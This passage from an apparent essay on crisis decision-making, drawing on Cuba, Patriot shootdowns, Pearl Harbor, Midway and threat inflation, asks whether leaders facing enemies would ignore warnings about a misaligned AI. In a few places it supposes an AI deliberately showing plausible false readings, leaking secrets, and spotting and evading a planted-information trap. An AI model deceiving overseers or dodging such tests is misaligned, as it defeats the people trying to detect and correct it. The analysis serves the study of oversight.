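The crew distrusted the aircraft more than the computer. They ignored a reliable source, which is wrongful suspicion, but they did so without deciding that the source was unreliable. An earlier mistake may have made this one more likely. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to treat an Iraqi aircraft as hostile, and it hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy removed the ship's captain. After that, captains in the Gulf had good reason to act on weaker evidence against an approaching aircraft, even if they trusted their computers as much as before. But the threat alone cannot explain the decision, because the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby, judged that the airliner was not a danger.

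In the two Patriot accidents of 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, soldiers made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not. The battery's crew had seconds to respond to what looked like an attack on them, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the Patriot system classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and another battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

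Here the operators were suspicious of the object in the sky but wrongly trusted the computer's description of it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators had some reason to do so, since the Army credited Patriot with stopping every ballistic missile it engaged in that war. Friendly pilots, however, came to fear Patriot. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot's instruments indicated an enemy missile site, and he fired at what was actually a Patriot radar tracking him.

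The ten days between the two Patriot shootdowns support the discounting thesis better than any of the other incidents. The Army had a visible loss and strong evidence of a fault, but it kept its batteries running because Iraq was still firing missiles and the troops had no substitute. That may have been the right decision, since withdrawing Patriot might have led to more deaths than it prevented, and the Army could change procedures without switching the batteries off. But its changes were too late or too limited to save the second aircraft.

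Conflict theory would explain much of the difference between these cases by the time available. NORAD's officers had several minutes and separate sensors to consult, while a Patriot crew had seconds and feared for their lives. But NORAD's officers also had good reason to require stronger evidence before acting, because a wrong decision could have contributed to a war that killed millions. There are too few cases to separate the effect of time from the effect of the stakes. Even so, a government that wants its soldiers to notice a faulty AI would do well to give them a second source of information that does not pass through the AI.

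The crews who doubted their machines all suspected a fault, because the numbers on their screens looked strange. Nobody at NORAD or in Petrov's bunker had to consider whether the computers were deceiving them on purpose. A machine that was trying to mislead them would have had reason to show plausible numbers.

### Horowitz's argument about retaliation

Several of these officers could wait for confirmation because their country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. In 1979 and 1980, the United States had missile submarines at sea that would survive a surprise attack. Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that states less confident in their second-strike capability are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

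A government whose satellites report incoming missiles can retaliate immediately or wait to see whether the report is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that retaliating against a false alarm does 100 units of harm. If the government's submarines are safe, waiting through a real attack does only 10 units more harm than retaliating at once, so it should retaliate immediately only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 91 per cent. If all its missiles sit in silos that the attack would destroy, waiting might do 100 units more harm, and the threshold drops to 50 per cent. A government in that position has a reason to want earlier alarms, and perhaps a machine that can respond before its leaders are dead.

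The Soviet Union built something like this. According to most accounts, if its Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets carrying the order to fire. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Horowitz expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than countries with safer arsenals. He contrasts Russian interest in nuclear-armed drones with the American decision to keep crews in the new B-21 bomber, whose commander in 2016 said he liked having a "man in the loop".

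If Horowitz is right, fear of an enemy leads to misplaced trust in AI mainly in states that doubt they could survive a first strike. Two equally hostile rivals can therefore handle AI differently because one has submarines that are more likely to survive an attack. Misplaced trust can also be dangerous before anyone gives a warning, because a state that fully trusts its automated alarms may remove the officers who watch them, leaving nobody in Petrov's position to question an alarm.

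Distrust of people can have the same effect. Horowitz points out that autocrats often fear their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. Such a ruler may feel safer with an algorithm that lets a few loyal people control the weapons than with many officers who might not be loyal. He could be a very suspicious leader and still trust his AI too much, because he distrusts the people it would replace.

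Horowitz, however, gives several reasons for armed forces to be careful. They want their weapons to work, they test them strictly, and commanders dislike losing control over anything that can cause mass destruction. He says people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, then too little, often after accidents, and finally about the right amount. He calls the middle stage a trust gap. His example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loaders to breech-loading rifles that already worked well. He adds that a small trust gap can be useful, because people who use a good algorithm to watch for missiles may be less prone to automation bias if they have doubts about it.

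Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to test these predictions, because states have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces. His examples also have other possible explanations. Russia may want uncrewed weapons because they can stay at sea for years, and a Pentagon official who praises human control may be describing policy rather than the final design. He also notes that China, whose nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's, has joined the United States, Britain and France in stating that it will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. That is somewhat at odds with his theory, though such a promise is easy to make and hard for others to check.

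## The Cuban missile crisis and other crises reconstructed from records

President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so historians can compare what his advisers said under the threat of nuclear war with what they later remembered saying. Few crises have left such good records. Kennedy and his advisers faced a dangerous enemy while depending on bombers, missiles and spy planes that could have started a war by accident. The tapes are therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether threat makes leaders overlook hazards on their own side.

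### How ExComm reached its decision

On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had sent the missiles in secret. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October, and Kennedy gathered the advisers who became known as ExComm. Kennedy had publicly warned Khrushchev in September not to put offensive weapons in Cuba, but Bundy later admitted, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that nobody had considered what to do if Khrushchev ignored the warning.

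At first Kennedy favoured an air strike, and much of the talk on 16 October was about how to carry one out. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire. Over the next few days Kennedy's advisers questioned the plan. According to *Thirteen Days*, a memoir by the president's brother Robert, they split into smaller groups, which wrote up the cases for bombing and for a naval blockade. The groups then swapped papers, criticised each other's and improved their own. The president stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely.

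The case for bombing weakened under questioning. A surprise attack on a small country reminded some members of Pearl Harbor, and it would kill many Russians. It might also leave some missiles intact. The general in charge of the Air Force's tactical aircraft confirmed to Kennedy on 21 October that a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of them, according to Morgan's (2023) survey of the scholarship, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. Historians now think Cuba had 36 medium-range missiles, so two to four might have survived. By then Kennedy had settled on a blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October. The blockade gave Khrushchev time to think, and Kennedy could still bomb later.

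The hardest day was Saturday 27 October. The day before, Khrushchev had offered in a letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Now, in a second letter, he demanded that the Americans also remove their 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally. During the day one American U-2 strayed over Siberia, and a Soviet crew shot down another over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy had said earlier that he would respond to a shootdown by attacking the missile site responsible, but he did not order the attack.

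Most of ExComm wanted to ignore the second letter and accept the terms of the first. Kennedy kept returning to the Jupiters, which were obsolete, and said much of the world would think the trade fair. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, persuaded him that Khrushchev might settle for less, and Kennedy agreed to offer only the promise not to invade. But that evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would also remove the Jupiters. Khrushchev accepted the next morning.

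### Janis's comparison with the Bay of Pigs

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Irving Janis, who co-developed conflict theory, presented ExComm's deliberations as the opposite of those before the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 Kennedy had let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Janis defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who speaks up, and take silence for consent. Janis thought Kennedy's advisers did this in 1961, but that eighteen months later many of the same men voiced their doubts and weighed the alternatives realistically.

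The Bay of Pigs is in one way closer to the AI case than the missile crisis is, because the faulty plan came from Kennedy's own side. The CIA vouched for it, and Kennedy failed to challenge its assumptions although he never liked it. Castro's Cuba was a much smaller danger to the United States in April 1961 than Soviet missiles were in October 1962, when Kennedy did question his generals. The discounting thesis predicts instead that he would question his own side less when the threat was greater.

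But more than the threat had changed since the Bay of Pigs, which had humiliated Kennedy. Afterwards he trusted the CIA less, and to some extent the military too, and he soon replaced the agency's director. Like the US Navy after the loss of Thresher, he may have become careful because his own side had let him down, regardless of how he felt about the enemy. In a master's thesis, *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, Beckner (2012) compared the two Cuban episodes with the administration's handling of Vietnam and judged that the same group went back to making poor decisions there.

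### What the tapes changed

When Janis wrote, researchers could not hear the tapes, and the fullest accounts came from people loyal to President Kennedy. *Thirteen Days* began as a draft meant to help Robert Kennedy run for president, and Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's former speechwriter, edited it heavily. These accounts described President Kennedy standing firm and making Khrushchev back down. They concealed the promise about the Jupiters, which stayed secret for about 25 years. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, accuses the memoirists of sometimes knowingly deceiving readers.

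Welch and Blight (1987), the first historians to check the memoirs against the tapes, still agreed with Janis on the main point. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, they studied the transcript of 27 October and concluded that ExComm had avoided the harmful effects of groupthink. They also found no sign that stress or tiredness had impaired anyone, despite a long-standing rumour that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had broken down. Sorensen remembered a "rancorous" meeting and George Ball, Rusk's deputy, remembered the hawks growing fiercer, but in the transcript nobody loses their temper and the supposed hawks hardly speak.

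In a footnote, Welch and Blight suggest that groupthink may also explain the hawks' silence. On this account, the hawks either kept their views from the president or later misremembered them. Vice President Lyndon Johnson said nothing while Kennedy was in the room and joined the discussion after Kennedy left. If senior officials hesitate to press the president to bomb Cuba, a junior engineer may find it even harder to tell him that the army's AI looks treacherous.

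The quality of ExComm's discussion may not have mattered much, because Kennedy made his most important decisions outside it. Without telling the group, he and Rusk prepared for the United Nations to propose a public exchange of the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba, in case Khrushchev refused everything else. Several members never learned that Robert Kennedy had met the Soviet ambassador. Kennedy used this freedom to avoid a war, but another president could set up an equally careful review of a suspect AI and then decide privately with friends who had championed it.

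Bernstein thinks much less of the talk itself, which he calls "sometimes spastic and frequently desultory". He also laments that ExComm rejected secret diplomacy so easily. On 18 October Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, advised Kennedy in a letter to approach Khrushchev privately first, since Kennedy could still turn to stronger measures if that failed. Nobody in the group pushed hard for the idea. A public blockade started a confrontation that either side might have lost control of, but a private approach would have given Khrushchev more time to finish the missile sites.

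The sociologist David Gibson studied the tapes as conversation, noting how members interrupted one another and which subjects they let drop. By Morgan's account of his work, the members chose the blockade although nobody could explain how it alone would make Khrushchev remove the missiles. To agree on it, they had to stop discussing some of its risks. One was that if the blockade failed, they would have to bomb missiles that had become ready to fire in the meantime. McNamara had said on the first day that they must avoid this, and nobody had refuted him. Leaders could drop a warning about their AI in the same way. Ministers might accept on Monday that it had failed a test and no longer mention this by Thursday, because every plan they were considering depended on the AI.

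A more recent criticism concerns what ExComm believed about the enemy. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, presented at a conference in January 2026, Qureshi argues that the group acted throughout on the false premise that Khrushchev had sent the missiles as part of a plot against West Berlin. In her view he was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and to covert American attacks on Cuba. The tapes give her some support. Bernstein notes that no member suggested Khrushchev might be protecting Cuba, although the United States had sponsored one invasion and was still running sabotage missions there. At one point Kennedy compared the missiles in Cuba to putting American missiles in Turkey, and someone had to tell him that he had already done so.

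Historians still disagree about whether Berlin motivated Khrushchev. Bernstein thinks the motive is possible but poorly supported, while Morgan says scholars have all but abandoned it because nobody has made a persuasive case. Morgan also points out that Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. The mistake, if it was one, did less harm than it might have. Khrushchev got a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiters in the settlement, which met both of the concerns Qureshi thinks the group had missed.

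Qureshi adds that the White House punished dissent by smearing Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser. Stevenson had suggested early on that the United States consider trading away the Jupiter missiles. The magazine article that damaged him most came out in December, too late to explain why anyone kept quiet in October. It could have discouraged other officials from dissenting in later crises, especially since few of them knew that Kennedy had made the trade himself.

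### How complex the leaders' thinking was

Psychologists have tried to measure leaders' thinking more objectively by scoring what they say for integrative complexity. UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* divides this into differentiation (seeing several sides of an issue) and integration (seeing how they are connected). Trained readers usually score each passage from 1 to 7. "The Russians only understand force" would score low. "Bombing would destroy most of the missiles but might cost us Berlin, so we need a step that puts pressure on Khrushchev and leaves him a way out" would score much higher.

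Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored the integrative complexity of Kennedy's officials before, during and after the crisis. Their scores stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments. This pattern fitted both the cognitive manager model, in which people think harder when a problem deserves it, and the disruptive stress model, in which severe or lasting stress wears down their ability to do so, although the two models make different predictions. Hawks and doves did not differ significantly, so simpler thinking does not seem to explain why the hawks wanted force. This is good evidence that leaders can keep reasoning under extreme threat, but it would be a stretch to say the threat improved their reasoning.

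*The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023) found a small effect in that direction across 142 international crises between 1918 and 2019. Morrison used software to score the complexity of 1.3 million paragraphs by American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. Average scores in a crisis ranged from 1.29 to 2.58. After allowing for each leader's usual level, scores were about 0.11 higher when the country faced a threat to its existence or a threat of grave damage, and about 0.07 lower when violence had set off the crisis. Morrison associates higher complexity with looking for information and taking time to decide, so the first result counts against the discounting thesis. The second fits the experiments in which anger made people fall back on old beliefs, since an attack gives people someone to blame.

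Both effects are small, and 0.11 is less than a tenth of the range. The scores also come largely from speeches and parliamentary debates, while Guttieri and colleagues found that Kennedy's officials spoke in significantly more complex terms in private than in public. A leader close to war may choose careful words to avoid provoking the enemy, without thinking any more carefully than usual. Suedfeld (2010) reported in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* that software scored complexity less accurately than people did, by enough to justify using the slower human method to predict how crises would end. The software may have improved since.

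Complex thinking can still be wrong. The highest complexity score in Morrison's data is Britain's in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, and Britain's score at Munich in 1938 is also near the top. British leaders saw many sides of the question but misjudged Hitler. A minister might reason about a treacherous AI with the same subtlety and wrongly decide to keep it.

### Two warnings about Cuba

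The Americans might have found the missiles a month earlier. On 30 August 1962 a U-2 strayed over Soviet territory for more than an hour, and on 8 September China shot down a Taiwanese U-2 with the type of anti-aircraft missile that the Soviets were installing all over Cuba. On 10 September, a day after the first nuclear missiles reached Cuba, a small group led by Bundy decided that flights over the middle of the island were too risky. For five weeks U-2 pilots photographed the island at an angle from its edge and found nothing, until CIA and military intelligence officers, who had reliable reports from agents, won permission for the flight of 14 October.

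Bundy's group had sensible reasons for its decision, and a shootdown in September could have caused its own crisis. But in heeding a warning about one of its own instruments, the group gave up most of the intelligence that instrument could provide, just when it was needed. The discounting thesis does not predict this mistake. A government that switched off an AI over a few worrying incidents might lose information about its enemy in the same way.

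ExComm ignored the warning about short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy worried constantly about the long-range missiles, and a CIA official remembered him asking first at every daily briefing whether their warheads had arrived. On 26 October John McCone, the CIA's director, showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna, a short-range rocket that could carry either an ordinary or a nuclear warhead, and said that Soviet troops in Cuba might have battlefield nuclear weapons. Nobody followed this up. The Soviets had sent 104 warheads for short-range weapons and had moved some nuclear-capable missiles close to the American base at Guantánamo Bay. American officials found out only in 1992, when a Soviet general told them at a conference.

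If Kennedy had ordered an invasion, the landing force might have met nuclear weapons that his generals had not planned for. Morgan attributes this oversight to motivated thinking by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to invade and did not look for reasons against it. Of everything in the crisis, this fits the discounting thesis best, because people who wanted a plan failed to examine evidence that it could end in disaster. But civilian officials also missed the danger, and many of them did not want an invasion. They may have had too much else to think about.

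### Dangers in the American forces

Some of the worst hazards of October 1962 came from American forces. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The U-2 that strayed over Siberia on 27 October had been sampling the air near the North Pole for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. Its pilot lost his way when the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert, took off from Alaska to protect him. Bundy's group had restricted flights over Cuba in September for fear of such an incident, but nobody had thought to cancel routine flights in the Arctic.

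The day before, the Air Force had launched an Atlas missile from Vandenberg in California out over the Pacific in a long-planned test. Since the start of the crisis, however, crews there had put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Any Soviet observer who knew this might have taken the launch for the start of an attack.

A precaution against saboteurs caused another scare. On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and rang the bell ordering nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving towards the aircraft and flashing his lights.

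On the morning of 28 October, around the time Washington heard that Khrushchev had accepted the deal, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. The office that normally told them when to expect satellites was busy with other crisis work. NORAD waited for an explosion, but none came. That afternoon a newly opened radar station at Laredo, Texas, mistook another satellite for two missiles. As in the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, nobody fired. But the search for enemy missiles had made these errors more likely, because it added hurriedly opened stations and interrupted the routine satellite notices.

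Sagan argues that such accidents are very hard to prevent in large organisations with many closely connected parts. Safety measures can themselves cause accidents, as the alarm at Volk Field did, and people who make mistakes have good reason to hide them, so leaders may never hear about the hazard. McNamara learned only in 1987 that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and land-based missiles, had sent the order for the highest alert short of war in plain language instead of code. A former official thought Power had done it to remind the Soviets of their weakness.

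Bernstein writes that ExComm generally ignored the chance that somebody in the American system would launch a missile by mistake. Kennedy himself deserves more credit. In June 1962 he had ordered locks for American nuclear weapons so that nobody could fire them without his authority. On the tape of a 22 October meeting, he worries that the crews of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey might fire if the Soviets attacked them. When Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, explained that NATO's standing plan called for nuclear war in that case, Kennedy insisted on a new order telling the crews to wait for his authorization, although Nitze thought the existing orders were enough.

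McNamara pressed the Navy in the same way. When he asked its chief, Admiral George Anderson, how American warships would force Soviet submarines to the surface, Anderson swore and told him it was none of his business. McNamara persisted, and for the rest of the crisis an officer briefed him every half hour. He also had the Navy work out a signal using small explosive charges dropped in the water, and the Americans sent Moscow an explanation of it. There is no evidence that the explanation reached the submarines. When one submarine surfaced on 27 October with an exhausted crew, its captain thought he was under attack and shouted that he would fire his nuclear torpedo, but another officer calmed him down.

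These episodes count against the claim that an enemy blinds leaders to dangers on their own side. Kennedy and McNamara looked for such dangers and overruled experts who told them not to worry. But they found only the dangers they could imagine, and one of their precautions nearly backfired. Nobody warned Kennedy about the Arctic flight or the bell at Volk Field, so he had no warning to discount. A president who asked equally good questions about his AI might still not hear about odd behaviour that an engineer had noticed but not reported.

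### Nineteen crises

One crisis cannot show whether careful procedures lead to good results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked at 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. They checked each for seven symptoms of poor decision-making that Janis and Mann had listed ten years earlier. Leaders show them if they:

- consider too few alternatives
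- lose sight of some of their objectives
- fail to examine the risks of the option they prefer
- search poorly for information
- favour information that suits them
- fail to look again at options they have rejected
- make no plans in case things go wrong

Outside experts then rated how each crisis had turned out. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase international conflict. If the result holds, leaders who ignore warnings tend to get worse outcomes. We can't tell from this study whether facing an enemy causes the symptoms, because every president in it was facing one.

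Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, criticized the study by Herek and colleagues using its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that new evidence showed their sources to be incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their seven criteria. Herek and colleagues defended their judgement of the crisis in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

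The tapes make Cuba harder to score. A researcher using only the memoirs might find no symptoms, while one who listened to the tapes might note that the group hardly considered secret diplomacy and did not follow up the photograph of the Luna. On 27 October it also made no plans for what to do once fighting had begun. Yet the crisis ended well. With only 19 cases, changing the scores of a few such crises could noticeably weaken the overall result.

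Bias in the sources might even have produced the result. Participants in a success write memoirs about how carefully they weighed everything, while participants in a failure blame one another for not listening. Anyone who counted symptoms from such accounts would find fewer in the successes, even if the leaders had behaved the same way each time.

In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) repeated the exercise with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and ratings by 21 experts. They also found that better handling of information went with better outcomes, and so did better organisation of advisers. The leaders' situation had very little effect on either the outcome or how well they handled information. If that is right, a dangerous enemy by itself does little to sharpen or dull a government's attention, and it matters more whether the president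 has arranged for people to challenge him. However, Schafer and Crichlow also scored their cases from published studies, so hindsight may have coloured their evidence too.

### Pearl Harbor and Midway

The war between Japan and the United States offers a closer comparison, because two admirals received warnings from largely the same people six months apart. On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, a "war warning" that named the Philippines and places in South-East Asia as likely targets. General Walter Short, the army's commander in Hawaii, was more worried about sabotage, and had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard. This made them an easy target when Japanese bombers arrived on 7 December. Radar operators had seen the bombers coming, but the officer they telephoned assumed that these were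 American planes due that morning. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took over the fleet, kept Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, and continued to rely on the codebreaker Joseph Rochefort. In May 1942 they told him that Japan would soon attack a place it called "AF", which they took to be Midway, a small American island base. Officials in Washington had doubts, so Rochefort's team had the base radio an uncoded report that its water plant had broken down. The Japanese soon reported that "AF" was short of water. Nimitz sent all three of his available aircraft carriers to lie in wait, and in early June they sank four Japanese carriers.

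In *Why Won't They Listen?* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl compares the two cases and argues that commanders listen to intelligence when they take the threat seriously and trust the people and methods behind the report. Kimmel knew that war was likely but did not expect it to begin in Hawaii, and intelligence had not yet done much to earn his trust. By June 1942 Nimitz had been at war with Japan for months, and the codebreakers had already helped him at the Battle of the Coral Sea. Facing an enemy seems to have made Nimitz more attentive to warnings. But Dahl also stresses that precise warnings are much more useful than general ones. Rochefort could read far more of the Japanese naval code in 1942 than in 1941, so Kimmel might have acted just as well on Nimitz's information.

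Both of Dahl's conditions would be harder to meet for a warning about an AI. Fighting Japan convinced Nimitz that Japan was dangerous, but fighting an enemy would not convince a commander that his own software was. Commanders could also repeat Short's mistake by guarding against saboteurs while the danger came from a system that everyone trusted. Rochefort's trick would be easier to borrow. Engineers who suspected an AI of leaking secrets could give it a false report that nobody else had seen and watch for signs that the report had leaked. A capable AI might recognise the trap and do nothing, so the engineers would learn much only if the report leaked.

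## Threat inflation: warnings about the enemy believed too readily

Believing a warning about the Japanese fleet helped Nimitz win at Midway, but leaders facing an enemy have also believed many warnings that were false or exaggerated. Threat inflation means presenting or believing a danger to be greater than the evidence supports. The warnings that leaders believe too readily are usually about the enemy rather than their own side, so threat inflation does not necessarily contradict the discounting thesis, even though it involves giving warnings too much weight.

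### Why people exaggerate threats

Some exaggeration of threats is honest. An analyst who can't see how many missiles an enemy has may assume the worst because guessing too low could be fatal. According to error management theory, this is the right approach when false alarms do little harm. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that Hitler had decided against a crash programme by June 1942, but still judges that the scientists were right to press ahead, given how little they knew.

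People can also exaggerate threats without meaning to. Johnson and Tierney (2019) argue in *Bad World* that leaders share the negativity bias, a tendency for bad information to affect people more than equally strong good information. In one experiment they describe, people found an angry face among happy ones faster than a happy face among angry ones. In another, people said how many lives a murderer would need to save, risking his own each time, before they would forgive him. The median answer was 25. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found a similar pattern in judgements of foreign armies. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

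Johnson and Tierney doubt that this is simply prudence. They say that if leaders deliberately gave bad news extra weight, the archives should contain evidence of it, and historians have found little or none. But officials rarely write down the reasons for a habit of caution, so the lack of records is weak evidence against prudence. Threat inflation is a common mistake, but leaders facing an enemy do not always make it. Johnson and Tierney say that clear cases of leaders underestimating a threat are rare, though Stalin in 1941 and Israel in 1973 are two famous ones. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American analysts expected a missile gap for only about three years and underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer.

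People can also use alarm to get what they want. Freedman's *War in Iraq* (2004) describes a long tradition of overstating dangers to prepare the public for sacrifice. The Cato Institute blames threat inflation on interest groups, which gain a great deal from an expansive foreign policy while everyone else shares the cost.

Threat inflation can be hard to tell from ordinary caution. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) offers four signs of it: claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case claims about many unrelated questions at once, a lower standard of proof for alarming than for reassuring intelligence, and circular reasoning.

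### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Khrushchev encouraged the fear by claiming in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that when his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

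By February 1960 the intelligence agencies had lowered their projections, but these were still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares the new projections with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
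| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The error came mainly from the missile itself, which was huge and ran on very cold fuel that crews could not leave in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts saw that the tests were continuing and expected the Soviets to deploy what they were testing. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too important for analysts to refuse. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates wrong but reasonable.

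There was evidence against a large Soviet missile force, however. In early 1960 analysts checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. One CIA official calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The estimators reasoned correctly that a lack of firm evidence did not mean there were no missiles, but it should still have made a large force seem less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts had a 30 per cent chance of finding no new sites if the Soviets had a large force and an 80 per cent chance if they had a small one. After finding none, an analyst who had thought the two equally likely should have lowered their estimate of the chance of a large force from 50 to about 27 per cent.

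Air Force intelligence officers instead thought the searchers must be missing something, and raised their projections later in 1960 while most of their colleagues lowered theirs. They may have sincerely believed this, but a larger Soviet force was also a good argument for more American bombers and missiles. John F. Kennedy, who was running for president, used the gap against the Eisenhower administration. The Arms Control Association cautions that nobody can be sure of the motives on either side.

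Officials who offered lower figures had to defend themselves. When Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, presented the new estimate to the Senate in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson announced that the committees meant to find out why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles then faced a hostile cross-examination. Meanwhile, Johnson, Kennedy and other influential senators often supported the Air Force generals who publicly warned of Soviet superiority.

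Much better evidence finally settled the dispute. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. (Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, remembered this estimate as four, but four is the later count.) Air Force intelligence still held out for about 50, partly on the grounds that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial force. This is close to the circular reasoning Kaufmann describes, because Soviet policy looked so threatening partly because of the missiles it was taken as evidence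 for.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003

From the summer of 2002, President George W. Bush and his officials argued that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had chemical and biological weapons, was close to acquiring nuclear ones, was working with al-Qaeda, and would attack the United States whatever the consequences for himself. In October, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq probably held at least 100 tons of chemical agents, and possibly 500.

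After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching for banned weapons. It found a small number of chemical munitions made before 1991, but no stockpiles. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

Kaufmann attributes the error to politics. He says Bush's officials had wanted to remove Hussein since early 2001 and chose intelligence for its usefulness. For example, they went on describing Hussein as a madman whom nothing could deter, even though the October estimate also concluded that he was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons. But Kaufmann goes too far in saying the intelligence agencies' own mistakes were not to blame. Official inquiries in 2004 and 2005 found that the agencies had been badly wrong about the weapons. Iraq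 had hidden weapons from inspectors in the early 1990s, so when analysts found nothing, many took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. Hussein made the mistake easier, as Khrushchev had, because he wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

Several people said at the time that the evidence was weak. The agencies had said that Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Some CIA officers doubted an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, nevertheless described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear inspectors in Iraq reported that they had found no evidence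 of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

The doubts about Curveball are the closest parallel to a warning about a misaligned AI, because they concerned a source the government relied on. To act on those doubts, officials would have had to give up one of their best arguments for war.

Kaufmann gives five reasons why public debate did not correct the exaggerations:

- Officials recast Hussein from a regional problem into a direct threat to Americans.
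- They controlled which intelligence the public saw.
- The public gives a president's word on foreign policy more weight than his critics'.
- The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to challenge him effectively.
- The attacks of 11 September 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis.

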